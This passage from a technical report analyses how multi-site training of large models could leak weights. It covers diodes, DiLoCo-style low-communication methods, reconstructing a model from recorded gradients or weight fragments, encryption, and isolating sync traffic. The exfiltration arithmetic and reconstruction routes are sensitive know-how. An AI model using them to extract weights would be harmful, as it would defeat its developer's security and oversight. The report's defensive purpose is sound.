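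An operator could install two diodes pointing in opposite directions. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), a manufacturer, recommends such pairs for two-way communication, with fixed controls on the types of data that may travel each way. OPSWAT's *Back to Back Optical Diode Solution* offers a similar arrangement for applications that need requests and responses. A pair can prevent ordinary network connections between the sites and restrict the format of what passes. But data still travels both ways, and in the example the outbound diode would have to carry at least 1.6 Tbit/s. Controlling direction therefore provides no protection, and the defense depends on whether the equipment can distinguish gradients from stolen weights.

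### What remains if one direction is cut

If the operator lets data flow only from A to B, site B can start from the same weights as A, receive A's gradient at every step and apply the same updates. It will follow A exactly but contribute nothing to the training, so making this arrangement permanent would turn site B into an expensive backup. Salpekar and colleagues use the same property to repair a copy of the model that has fallen behind after a failure. The copy fetches the weights from the end of the previous step and sends a gradient of zeros in the current one. The all-reduce then brings it to the same state as the others, although it has done no training in that step.

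B could also compute gradients of its own and add them to A's. The two models would then differ after the first step, because B's updates would contain information that A never received. From then on, B would be applying gradients computed for A's weights to different weights, and those gradients would become less useful to B as the models drifted apart. At best, B would end up with a somewhat better model, and A would have gained nothing from the second site.

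In both cases, A still sends 2 TB every 10 seconds. The diode blocks outbound traffic from B but not from A, so a thief can still take the model from A. B could instead generate practice answers for reinforcement learning and return them through a capped link, but A would have to send it fresh weights. Even one refresh a day would send the equivalent of one model copy a day, 365 times what A's cap allows.

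### Training apart and merging once

The remaining option is to block synchronization in both directions. The two sites would start from the same weights, train on different data for the whole run, and combine their models at the end. Staff could carry one site's weights to the other on drives, as Greenblatt suggested for finished models, so the weights would never cross the network. Both sites could keep their outbound caps throughout and receive software and training data through inbound diodes.

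The difficulty is that the merged model may perform poorly. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights entry by entry, but a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then combines unrelated units and usually produces a network that works badly. This is less likely when both copies start from the same weights, and if they also stay close during training, their average can be better than either one. The longer they train apart, the less reason there is to expect the average to keep what each has learned.

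Low-communication methods average the copies every so often and restart them from the result, which limits how far they drift apart. Merging only once, at the end of the run, is the extreme case. In one test, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on four clusters, merging their updates every 64 steps. This worked when all four clusters merged at the same time. When each merged on its own schedule and their speeds varied by up to 10%, a simple version of the method failed to converge, and larger speed differences made the problem worse. The cause was out-of-date updates rather than a long interval, so the test does not measure how well a one-time merge would work, but it does show that copies can become hard to combine after much less separation than a full training run.

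The developer could instead keep both models, run every prompt through each and average their predictions. This avoids mixing the weights but roughly doubles the computation needed for each prompt. It also isn't equivalent to using a single model trained on all the data, because neither model had access to what the other learned.

Separate training also leaves two models to protect, and a thief would need to steal only one. Halfway through the run, before any merge, each site already has a 2 TB model that works on its own. By the end, each model has received half of the run's total computation. Quality improves slowly with added computation, so each may be only somewhat worse than a single model that had received all of it.

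## How do low-communication methods reduce the traffic, and what do they cost in model quality?

Low-communication methods let the sites train separately between exchanges, so they send tens to thousands of times less data than ordinary data parallelism. In controlled tests on models with up to 10 billion parameters, training with two copies matched the quality of ordinary training, while training with four or eight usually gave slightly worse results. The effect on quality for much larger models is unknown.

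### DiLoCo step by step

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model on their own data. With two sites, one round works as follows:

1. Sites A and B start from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Nothing crosses the link, and the sites end up with different weights, θ_A and θ_B.
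3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its outer gradient: Δ_A = θ_old − θ_A and Δ_B = θ_old − θ_B.
4. An all-reduce averages the two: Δ = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2.
5. Both sites apply the same outer update to θ_old and begin the next round from the result.

The simplest outer update would subtract Δ from θ_old, which gives (θ_A + θ_B) / 2, the plain average of the two models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past outer gradients:

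v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

The outer learning rate η is 0.7 and the momentum μ is 0.9. Suppose a weight starts the first round at 0.50 and reaches 0.46 at site A and 0.48 at site B. The average outer gradient is 0.03, so plain averaging would give 0.47. With momentum, the weight moves by 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.9 × 0.03), or about 0.04, to 0.46. If it keeps moving in the same direction, later steps get longer. Plain averaging performed poorly in the 2023 tests.

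The outer gradient has one value for every weight, so each exchange is as large as in data parallelism, but it happens only once every H steps. With H = 500, each site in the running example would send 2 TB every 83 minutes. This would cut its daily traffic from 17 PB to 35 TB and its average rate from 1.6 Tbit/s to 3.2 Gbit/s.

Peak traffic does not fall, because the whole 2 TB becomes ready to send at once and the chips wait for the exchange to finish. Over a 3.2 Gbit/s link, the exchange would take 83 minutes, as long as the training before it, so the run would last twice as long. Limiting the wait to 5% of the training time, the allowance in Epoch AI's 10 GW study, requires a 64 Gbit/s link.

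Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. With H = 300, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing half the time fell from 126.5 to 0.7 Gbit/s, a factor of about 180. To keep them computing 95% of the time, it fell from 324 to 13 Gbit/s, a factor of only 24. Data parallelism can send gradients during the backward pass, but the original DiLoCo stops training during an exchange.

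Douillard, Feng and colleagues first tested DiLoCo by training eight copies of a small, 150-million-parameter model with H = 500, starting from a partly trained model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation. A single copy trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took eight times as long.

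They also varied H from 50 to 2,000. Increasing it from 50 to 1,000 steps cut communication between sites by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by 2.9%. They described the loss of quality as very mild up to 1,000 steps. In the running example, 2,000 steps would take about five and a half hours, but that model is more than 6,000 times as large as the one they tested.

### Smaller bursts and less waiting

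Streaming DiLoCo reduces peak traffic by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanging them at different times (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*). Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges. If the running example had 100 equal fragments and H = 100, one fragment would be sent at each step, and the link would carry a steady stream instead of a burst every 17 minutes.

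The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A few steps later, each site receives the averaged update and blends it with its own current version of the fragment. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommended at most five steps, which would give each fragment in the example 50 seconds to cross the link.

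The third change is to send each value of the outer gradient as a 4-bit number. The receiving site adds the values in 32-bit precision, so rounding errors do not build up during the addition. A fragment with one hundredth of the example model would then take up 5 GB.

The researchers compared the full Streaming DiLoCo method with data parallelism by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of text. They used two copies of the model, which Streaming DiLoCo synchronized at intervals of 100 steps (H = 100). Both methods reached a loss of 2.45. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 TB over the run and Streaming DiLoCo 11 TB, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronizing less often reduced traffic by a factor of 100, and sending shorter numbers reduced it by a further factor of 4. The researchers estimated that over a 1 Gbit/s link the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism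 and under 9 hours with Streaming DiLoCo.

### Sites that do not wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still needs all sites to keep pace, so one slow or broken site can hold up the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this dependence (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It replaces the direct exchange between sites with a central synchronizer, a form of parameter server. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) because adding up and updating weights takes far less computation than training.

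Each group of training chips, called a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to the synchronizer. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. Those learners send their weights for the fragment rather than differences. The synchronizer combines the weights, giving more influence to learners that have processed more text, then applies the outer update and returns the new fragment. A learner that was offline misses the exchange and catches up later.

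The quorum can be as small as one, but merging too soon harms the model. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model and eight learners of different speeds, waiting for all eight gave an average score of 37.6 on vision tasks but kept the chips busy only 84% of the time. With a quorum of one, the chips were never idle, but the score fell to 25.7. When the synchronizer used spare time to wait briefly for more learners, the score rose to 37.0, still with no idle time.

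A chart in Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, gives the bandwidth needed across eight data centers as 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism and 0.84 Gbit/s for the new method. The paper's appendix supports the chart's label of eight data centers. The figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, 4-bit updates and chips that compute 95% of the time. For two data centers, the figures are lower, at 113 and 0.49 Gbit/s, because each data center in a ring of eight sends 1.75 times as much data as each one in a pair.

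The simulation's bandwidth estimate looks low. In the experiments, the team exchanged every fragment once in 24 steps. At one second per step, sending 5 billion 4-bit values in that time takes an average of 0.83 Gbit/s between two data centers, more than the 0.49 Gbit/s in the appendix. Either the simulation used a longer interval between exchanges or it underestimates the bandwidth needed. Even at 0.83 Gbit/s, the method would need less than a hundredth of the bandwidth that data parallelism does.

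The same team also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center and, according to Douillard, more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization over the same links. The paper calls the comparison with conventional synchronization somewhat contrived, since a developer planning a large synchronous run would arrange for more bandwidth. It gives no quality results for this model, so the run is evidence only about speed.

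### Sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo compresses the outer gradient much further by sending only its largest values. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the version they used to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. The software divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 values. It sends the 64 largest in each block, rounded to 2 bits, and keeps everything it left out in an error record e:

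sent = round(largest 64 of (0.95 × e_old + Δ))

e_new = 0.95 × e_old + Δ − sent

A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction builds up in the record until it is large enough to send. Each transmitted value takes 14 bits, 2 for the value itself and 12 for its position in the block. A block of 4,096 values takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which is 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits, or 73 times less than at 16 bits. An exchange in the running example would shrink from 2 TB to 27 GB.

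Other tests found such strong compression harmful. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues reduced the outer gradient to 4 bits per value, the loss on unseen text rose by 0.09%, but at 2 bits it rose by 32%. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found that dropping values worked significantly worse than shortening all of them. Neither paper describes an error record in these tests, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Douillard, Rush and colleagues name another variant, MuLoCo, which replaces the AdamW optimizer with Muon, as a possible way to compress updates further.

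### Gossip and central servers

In gossip methods, each site averages with one partner at a time instead of with all the others. The copies of the model never agree completely, but a failed link doesn't stop the whole exchange. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan et al., 2026), the sites average their weights in the background while they train. They can also average their latest outer gradients with a partner before continuing, but if they skip this step, they never have to wait.

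Combining gossip with background averaging improved chip use in tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, and training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it. Gossip would help little in the running example, because with two sites, averaging with one partner is the same as averaging with everyone. Background averaging would still avoid the wait, but each site would have to send a full set of weights every round.

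Di-PS, the parameter server system described earlier, sends whole models at 4 bytes per weight, so an exchange in the example would transfer 4 TB, twice the size of an uncompressed 16-bit outer gradient.

The table applies published settings to the running example, assuming that the sites exchange only outer gradients and spread the traffic evenly over time.

| Method and setting | Sent by each site per full exchange | Average rate | Model-copy equivalents per day |
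|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 TB every 10 seconds | 1,600 Gbit/s | 8,640 |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 16 bits | 2 TB every 83 minutes | 3.2 Gbit/s | 17 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 0.5 TB every 17 minutes | 4 Gbit/s | 22 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, H = 24, 4 bits | 0.5 TB every 4 minutes | 17 Gbit/s | 90 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 30, 2 bits | 27 GB every 5 minutes | 0.7 Gbit/s | 4 |

Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo send more data per day than the original DiLoCo because they synchronize at shorter intervals. Their main advantage is that they need less peak bandwidth and waste less time. Even SparseLoCo would send about 1,400 times as much data as the example's outbound cap allows.

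### How much quality the separation costs

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo and data parallelism. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings separately for each method and giving both the same amount of text. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo's copies of the model exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss differed from data parallelism's; a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

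| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The quality penalty shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of copies. Adding copies may hurt quality partly because their updates partially cancel when averaged. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that updates from different copies, called outer gradients, point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of many is much shorter than any one of them. They corrected for this by averaging the updates' lengths and directions separately. With 16 copies, this raised a small model's average score on text tasks from 52.7 to 54.5.

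The column for one copy shows that DiLoCo beats data parallelism even when there are no other copies to exchange updates with, because the outer momentum improves training on its own. Part of DiLoCo's apparent success therefore comes from a better optimizer, which a developer could use at one site. Compared with the single copy, a 10-billion-parameter model was no worse when trained as two copies and about 0.5% worse when trained as four.

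Even differences this small can take substantial extra computation to make up. In the study's formulas, loss is roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.095, and the amount of training text grows with the model. To make up for a loss that is 0.3% too high, a developer would need a model about 3% larger and about 6% more computation. Making up for the 1.1% higher loss with eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters would take roughly a quarter more computation.

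A separate test varied the synchronization interval H from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results, but for longer intervals the loss rose with H. The rise was smaller for larger models, which suggests that they could synchronize less often. But the test did not go beyond 300 steps, and the 2,000-step result comes only from the 150-million-parameter model.

A longer run by Douillard, Rush and colleagues supports the finding that the penalty is small. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, once with data parallelism and once with eight decoupled learners. The decoupled model averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.8 on vision tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the data-parallel model. Simulated hardware failures, at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, hardly changed the scores.

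The same paper's other results are more mixed. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 141 billion tokens scored slightly higher on text than its data-parallel counterpart, but 0.9 points lower on vision. After further training to answer questions, the decoupled 5-billion-parameter model scored lower than the ordinary one on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such large differences in both directions suggest that single runs are too noisy to reveal a small loss of quality.

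### Decentralized runs and the distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B is a much larger model, but nobody trained a matching version with data parallelism. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with at least eight recent NVIDIA GPUs join the run. Participants exchanged updates through cloud storage, and a blockchain system rewarded those whose updates reduced the loss. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described it as the largest training run of this kind, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

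Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two models trained in ordinary data centers scored slightly lower, with Meta's older Llama 2 70B at 65.6% and the 65-billion-parameter LLM360 K2 at 65.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below Llama 2 70B at 84.3% and K2 at 82.9%. The three models used different data and different amounts of it, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of SparseLoCo. The results do show that very sparse updates can produce a working model of this size.

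Earlier decentralized runs did worse than Covenant-72B on the same knowledge test. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCo on up to 112 GPUs, scored 32.7%. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with a different compression method, scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing. Both models differ from Covenant-72B in too many ways to attribute the gap to communication.

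These runs are much smaller than frontier training runs. The running example has a trillion parameters, 100 times as many as the largest model Charles and colleagues tested and 14 times as many as Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1 used about 100 GPUs, compared with 100,000 in Meta's multi-building jobs. Di-PS comes closer in hardware, training a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 chips.

Extending the trend from small models to large ones is risky. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for four copies predicts a slightly lower loss for DiLoCo than for data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, but DiLoCo's actual loss was 0.3% higher. Taken literally, their formulas also imply that eight copies would beat a single copy above a few tens of billions of parameters, which is hard to believe. The experiments support a small penalty at moderate sizes, but they provide no reliable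 estimate for a trillion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models add another uncertainty. During training, the developer has to spread the work evenly among the experts, but each separated copy of the model can balance it only across its own data. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found results comparable to those of data parallelism, though their models were still small, using 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token.

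Whether the reduction in traffic is worth even a small penalty depends on the price of bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the network for a 10 GW run would cost far less than the data centers, so a developer who could lay the fiber might do better to synchronize at every step than to pay for 6% more computation. Low-communication methods are more attractive where fast links are unavailable or where a developer wants to use spare chips at many sites.

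## What would someone who recorded the link obtain?

If the traffic were readable, an observer would usually obtain either the model's weights or the changes to them. The main exception is a run in which each site holds only some of the layers. When the sites exchange weights, a recording lasting minutes or less contains a complete copy of the model. When they exchange only changes, the observer usually also needs an earlier version of the model to apply them to. If the operator encrypts the link, the value of a recording depends on the chance of getting the keys while the model is still valuable.

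### Updates add up to the model

Every training step adds an update to the weights, so

final weights = initial weights + sum of all updates.

Anyone who knows the weights at one moment and every update after it can calculate the weights at any later moment.

In ordinary data parallelism, someone who reads both directions of the link gets the averaged gradient for every step. Someone who reads only one direction of a two-site all-reduce gets the average for half of the weights and only one site's share for the other half. To turn gradients into updates, the observer also needs the optimizer settings, such as the learning rate at each step. The observer can compute Adam's running averages from past gradients.

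The missing pieces can be very small. The settings fit in a short file, and software usually generates the initial weights from a single number, the seed. Someone with the training code and the seed could recreate all 2 TB of starting weights in the running example. A cap of 5.5 GB a day does not stop a few kilobytes from leaving. Some runs start from a published model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the developer Prime Intellect started its INTELLECT-2 run from QwQ-32B, which anyone can download.

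The initial weights also matter less as a run goes on. At every step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. With illustrative values of 0.0001 and 0.1, each step removes 0.001% of a weight. In the running example, 92% of a weight's starting value would remain after a day, but only 0.02% after 100 days. An observer who had read every gradient of a 100-day run could come close to the final weights without knowing the initial ones, except for any weights that the developer exempts from the shrinking.

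An observer who starts with a week-old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) needs the 60,480 gradients sent since then, or 121 PB from each site. If the traffic is readable, the observer can apply each gradient as it arrives and then discard it, storing only the weights and the optimizer state.

### Outer gradients are weight differences

In the earlier DiLoCo example, site A moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.46, so its outer gradient for that weight was 0.04. Anyone who knows the starting value of 0.50 can subtract 0.04 to get A's new value, without knowing how A trained it. Someone with one complete outer gradient and the weights from the previous exchange can therefore reconstruct site A's copy of the whole model.

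To follow the shared model over many rounds, the observer also needs the outer learning rate, the momentum setting and the running total of past outer gradients. A full checkpoint would normally include that total. With H = 500, bringing a week-old checkpoint up to date takes 121 exchanges, or 242 TB from each site.

### When the weights themselves cross

If the developer shards the weights across both sites, the traffic from a single training step contains the complete model, with 1 TB of weights sent in each direction. Someone who recorded that traffic would not need an earlier checkpoint or any optimizer settings to obtain the weights.

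Reinforcement learning also sends full copies of the model over the link if a second site generates the practice answers. Epoch AI notes that the machines generating these answers often use a version of the model only two to five training steps old.

Decoupled DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains independently and a central synchronizer merges the results, also sends weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports experiments in which each group divided its model into 24 fragments and sent one at every step, so the synchronizer received a full set of weights from each group every 24 steps. With 5 billion parameters, 2 bytes per weight and one-second steps, each group would send 10 GB every 24 seconds, or 3.3 Gbit/s. In the running example, each group would send 2 TB every four minutes.

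The same paper's bandwidth simulation also gives 3.3 Gbit/s, but for outer gradients passing between eight data centers. It gives 1.9 Gbit/s for two data centers, so the match is a coincidence.

The 24 fragments come from different training steps, but the assembled copy would probably still work, because each group also receives its updates one fragment at a time and so trains with a similar mixture of steps.

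Whether these fragments cross the link between sites depends on where the operator puts the synchronizer. Decoupled DiLoCo divided the synchronizer into as many parts as there were groups of chips. If each part is at the same site as its group, the weights stay inside the site, and the parts exchange only outer gradients over the link. If the whole synchronizer is at site A, site B's weights cross the link to reach it, and the updated weights cross back.

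Even with the better placement, full copies of the weights sometimes have to cross the link. A group that has been offline for too long, or that joins partway through, gets the current weights and optimizer state from another group. The paper puts this transfer at three times the size of the weights, which would be 6 TB in the example. Someone who recorded it would obtain the starting weights, which outer gradients don't include.

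### Compression does not hide the model

Rounding the updates or sending only the largest ones discards information before transmission, but the sites build their shared model from the same compressed updates that cross the link. An observer who reads both directions and has the same starting point and settings can therefore repeat the calculation and get the same shared weights. The observer misses only what stays at each site, such as its local optimizer state and its record of unsent changes.

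Heavier compression could make the recording less valuable only by also making the model worse. In tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, rounding outer gradients to 4 bits barely changed the loss, while rounding them to 1 bit raised it by 83%. Someone who recorded the 4-bit run would get a good model from a quarter of the traffic a 16-bit run would need.

Sparse updates make gaps in a recording harder to repair. In each SparseLoCo exchange, a site sends changes for only 1.6% of the weights, and it does not send the same change again. If the observer misses an exchange, those weights remain slightly wrong in the observer's copy. Missing a fragment of the actual weights does less damage, because a newer version follows 24 steps later.

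The table shows how much readable traffic the observer would have to record to obtain the current weights in the running example. In every case, the observer must also know the model's design to put the numbers in the right places.

| What crosses the link | Earlier checkpoint | Traffic needed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | one week old | 121 PB |
| Outer gradients, H = 500, 16 bits | one week old | 242 TB |
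| SparseLoCo updates, H = 30 | one week old | 55 TB |
| Decoupled DiLoCo fragments, synchronizer at one site | none | 2 TB (one direction is enough) |
| Weights sharded over both sites | none | 1 TB |

### Splitting the model so that no site has all of it

In pipeline parallelism, where each site holds different layers, an observer of the link sees activations and their gradients but no weights. A thief who breaks into one site gets only half the model. This protection ends once the developer brings the halves together, for example in a backup or to run the finished model.

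Pluralis, a research lab that trains models on many contributors' computers over the internet, works on this approach. It has trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens using 330 contributed machines. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis also developed a way to shrink activations by a factor of up to 100. If this worked in the running example, each site would send about 3.3 GB per step, or 28 TB a day, which is still the size of 14 copies of the model.

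Dividing a model among strangers creates the risk that one of them will leave and rejoin under new names until they have collected every part. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose making parts collected at different times incompatible. At regular intervals, the software picks a random invertible matrix T for each boundary between two parts. It multiplies the last weights before the boundary, V, by T, and the first weights after it, U, by the inverse of T:

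(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U.

The two changes cancel out, so the model still computes the same function. To illustrate with single numbers, if V is 2 and U is 3, their product is 6. If T is 5, V becomes 10 and U becomes 0.6, and the product is still 6. But multiplying the old V by the new U gives 1.2 instead of 6.

Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines in a network that has 20 parts and ten copies of each. Without the changing matrices, the attacker would almost certainly collect every part within a million rounds of random assignments. With the matrices, the attacker must collect all 20 parts within three consecutive rounds. By the paper's formula, the chance of this happening in a million rounds is below 1 in 10²⁴.

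Long and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair a model assembled from mismatched parts. They used a model with about 1 billion parameters and treated each layer as a separate part. Before further training, the assembled model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that perplexity from scratch.

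In tests, changing the matrices every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. Changing them every 30 seconds while running a finished model was estimated to add 3% to delay, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. Training quality was almost unchanged, but it was tested only on small GPT-2-type models, and the network was simulated on a single machine.

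The method would protect a developer with two large sites much less than it protects a network of strangers. The tiny probabilities depend on having many parts and an attacker with a very small share of the machines. With two sites there are only two parts, and an intruder inside both at the same time gets a matching pair. The method would help if the intruder copied one half in March and the other in June, because the halves would not match.

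Traffic on the link must still be kept secret, because one side of each boundary generates the matrix and sends it to the other. An observer who could read it would learn how to make the two halves fit. Long and colleagues also describe how an attacker who saw activations for identical text at both times could calculate the missing matrix, though they consider this impractical and easy to prevent. Their design assumes secure connections between the machines, so it protects against dishonest participants but not against someone who can read the traffic.

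The 60% result is also less reassuring against a rich attacker. Long and colleagues argue that a small group could not afford even a tenth of the computation for a large model, but a state or rival developer that could afford all of it would still save up to 40%. It is unclear whether the result holds for much larger models.

The method also has a safety drawback. Long and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents people from inspecting the weights or disabling the model. Outsiders could not examine the model's internals for signs of dangerous behavior, and someone running a harmful service could use the method to avoid a shutdown.

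### What a recording is worth if the link is encrypted

If the operator encrypts the link, the recorder gets ciphertext, which looks random without the key. The recorder can still see how much data passes and when. A burst of 2 TB every 10 seconds would suggest a gradient with a trillion 16-bit values. The operator can hide this pattern by filling the quiet periods with dummy data.

Encryption also increases the storage needed for a long recording, because ciphertext does not compress and, without the key, the recorder can't add up the gradients and keep only the sum. Storing both directions of the running example for 100 days would take 3.5 exabytes (3.5 million TB). DiLoCo with H = 500 would reduce this to about 7 PB. If the weights themselves cross the link, the recorder can delete older data and keep only the last few terabytes.

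If someone later obtains a key, the damage depends on how much traffic that key covers. Operators can change keys often and destroy the old ones, so that each key decrypts only a short stretch of the recording. If the key changed every hour, one stolen key would reveal 360 gradients in the example, which are of little use without a checkpoint from about the same time. If the link carried Decoupled DiLoCo's weight fragments instead, the same key would reveal 15 complete copies of the model.

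Someone who recorded the link might also wait for a way to break the encryption. Nobody knows a practical attack on well-implemented ciphers with 256-bit keys. The step in which the two ends agree on a key is more vulnerable, because a large quantum computer could break the older methods still in wide use. Newer methods are designed to resist such computers, but adopting them later does not protect traffic already recorded.

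Meanwhile, the model loses some of its value. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for frontier training has recently grown about fivefold each year. If that continued, the newest models would have used 125 times as much computation as a model decrypted three years after its training, so a competitor would gain little from the older model. Epoch AI also calculated that Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, could at its peak speed have matched the scale of GPT-4's training in about 100 days.

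A model's potential for misuse may outlast its value to competitors. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so when better models exist, although defenders may be better prepared by then. A developer worried mainly about competitors may need the encryption to last only a few years, while one worried about misuse may need it to last for decades.

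## Can synchronization traffic be separated from ordinary outbound traffic?

An operator can give synchronization traffic its own fibers, ports and switches, so that the gateway for ordinary outbound traffic keeps its low cap. It is much harder to show that only gradients travel over the fast link, because a copy of the weights can have the same size and format as a gradient. The most direct check would be to repeat some training steps and compare the results with what the site sent. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this between two training sites.

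| Separation | What it controls | Can operators build it now? |
|---|---|---|
| By route | where fast traffic can go | yes, though some large networks share equipment with other traffic |
| By form | which machines send, in what format and when | the components exist, but there is no public example on a training link |
| By volume | how much data leaves | yes, but it cannot tell a gradient from weights of the same size |
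| By content | whether the data really are gradients | not yet demonstrated |

### Separate routes

In the running example, each site would have two exits. Logs, test scores and reports would leave through a gateway capped at 0.5 Mbit/s. Gradients would go to the other site over the 1.6 Tbit/s link, through switches that have no cable to the gateway. An intruder could still send weights over the fast link, but they would arrive at a site that already holds them and has the same cap on its own gateway.

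Large operators already run separate networks inside their data centers. Meta's *RoCE network distributed AI training at scale* (2024) describes training clusters with two independent networks. The backend carries the exchanges between GPUs, while the frontend carries training data, logs and checkpoints. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* reports a similar division at Microsoft, where one network connects the AI chips and another brings them user and training data.

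Meta built its backend so that it could develop and expand the training network independently, and the design leaves two gaps in the protection of weights. Every training rack connects to both the backend and the frontend, so an intruder who controls a rack's servers could move data from one network to the other. Checkpoints also travel over the frontend, so full copies of the model share a network with the logs. For an outbound cap to work, the operator would have to keep the checkpoint storage inside the weight enclave and put the capped gateway beyond it.

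Between sites, the separation is less clear. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* claims that Microsoft's long-distance AI network carries no general cloud traffic. Microsoft calls the network dedicated but does not explicitly say that it excludes such traffic. The network also connects older supercomputers and carries many kinds of AI work, so it has more endpoints than a link reserved for one training run.

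Meta uses a layer of switches called backend aggregation to join data centers in different regions into one cluster. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), this layer can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions, at least 10,000 times the average rate in the running example. The regional networks also connect to Meta's backbone at this layer. Meta has two backbones, and its *10X Backbone* (2025) explains that one leads to the sites where the company connects to outside carriers. There may therefore be a physical path from the training machines to the outside world, in which case only the configuration of the equipment separates gradients from ordinary outbound traffic.

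Google's cross-site training runs share the Jupiter network with other traffic. Koley and Singh describe the network between campuses as a global network that serves many users and consists of isolated parts called shards, each with its own control, data and management systems. Google could reserve a shard for training, but they do not say that it does. They write that Virgo, Google's dedicated network for AI chips, can extend over several data centers. That would separate synchronization traffic from other traffic more cleanly.

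A physically separate route is the strongest of the four separations because staff can check it by tracing cables, and an intruder cannot undo it with software. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya similarly argues that when monitoring AI data centers, the location of a wire is better evidence than the addresses in the packets. Some data centers keep their computing, storage and general networks physically apart, while others merge some of them.

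Synchronization traffic does not need to cross the public internet. Fressancourt and colleagues note that a training run spread over a few data centers can stay on private lines under one operator's control, whereas traffic to customers cannot. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would still forbid a dedicated link, because it allows no direct network connections between weight enclaves at different facilities. It requires encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the cap.

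### A gateway that accepts only one kind of message

Synchronization traffic is unusually regular. Meta found that training produces fewer and less varied data flows than other data center work, usually in repetitive and predictable patterns. In the running example, the developers know before training starts that site A exchanges gradients only with site B, that each gradient has a trillion values, and that each site sends 2 TB per step.

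A fixed-function gateway, a device built for one task, could check traffic against these facts. It would accept data only from listed machines. Each message would have to contain a step number, a position in the gradient and a block of 16-bit values of exactly the right length. The gateway would reject a second message for the same position and would send nothing more for a step once that step's 2 TB had passed. The NIST control on which the SL5 cap builds already lists devices that enforce strict formats.

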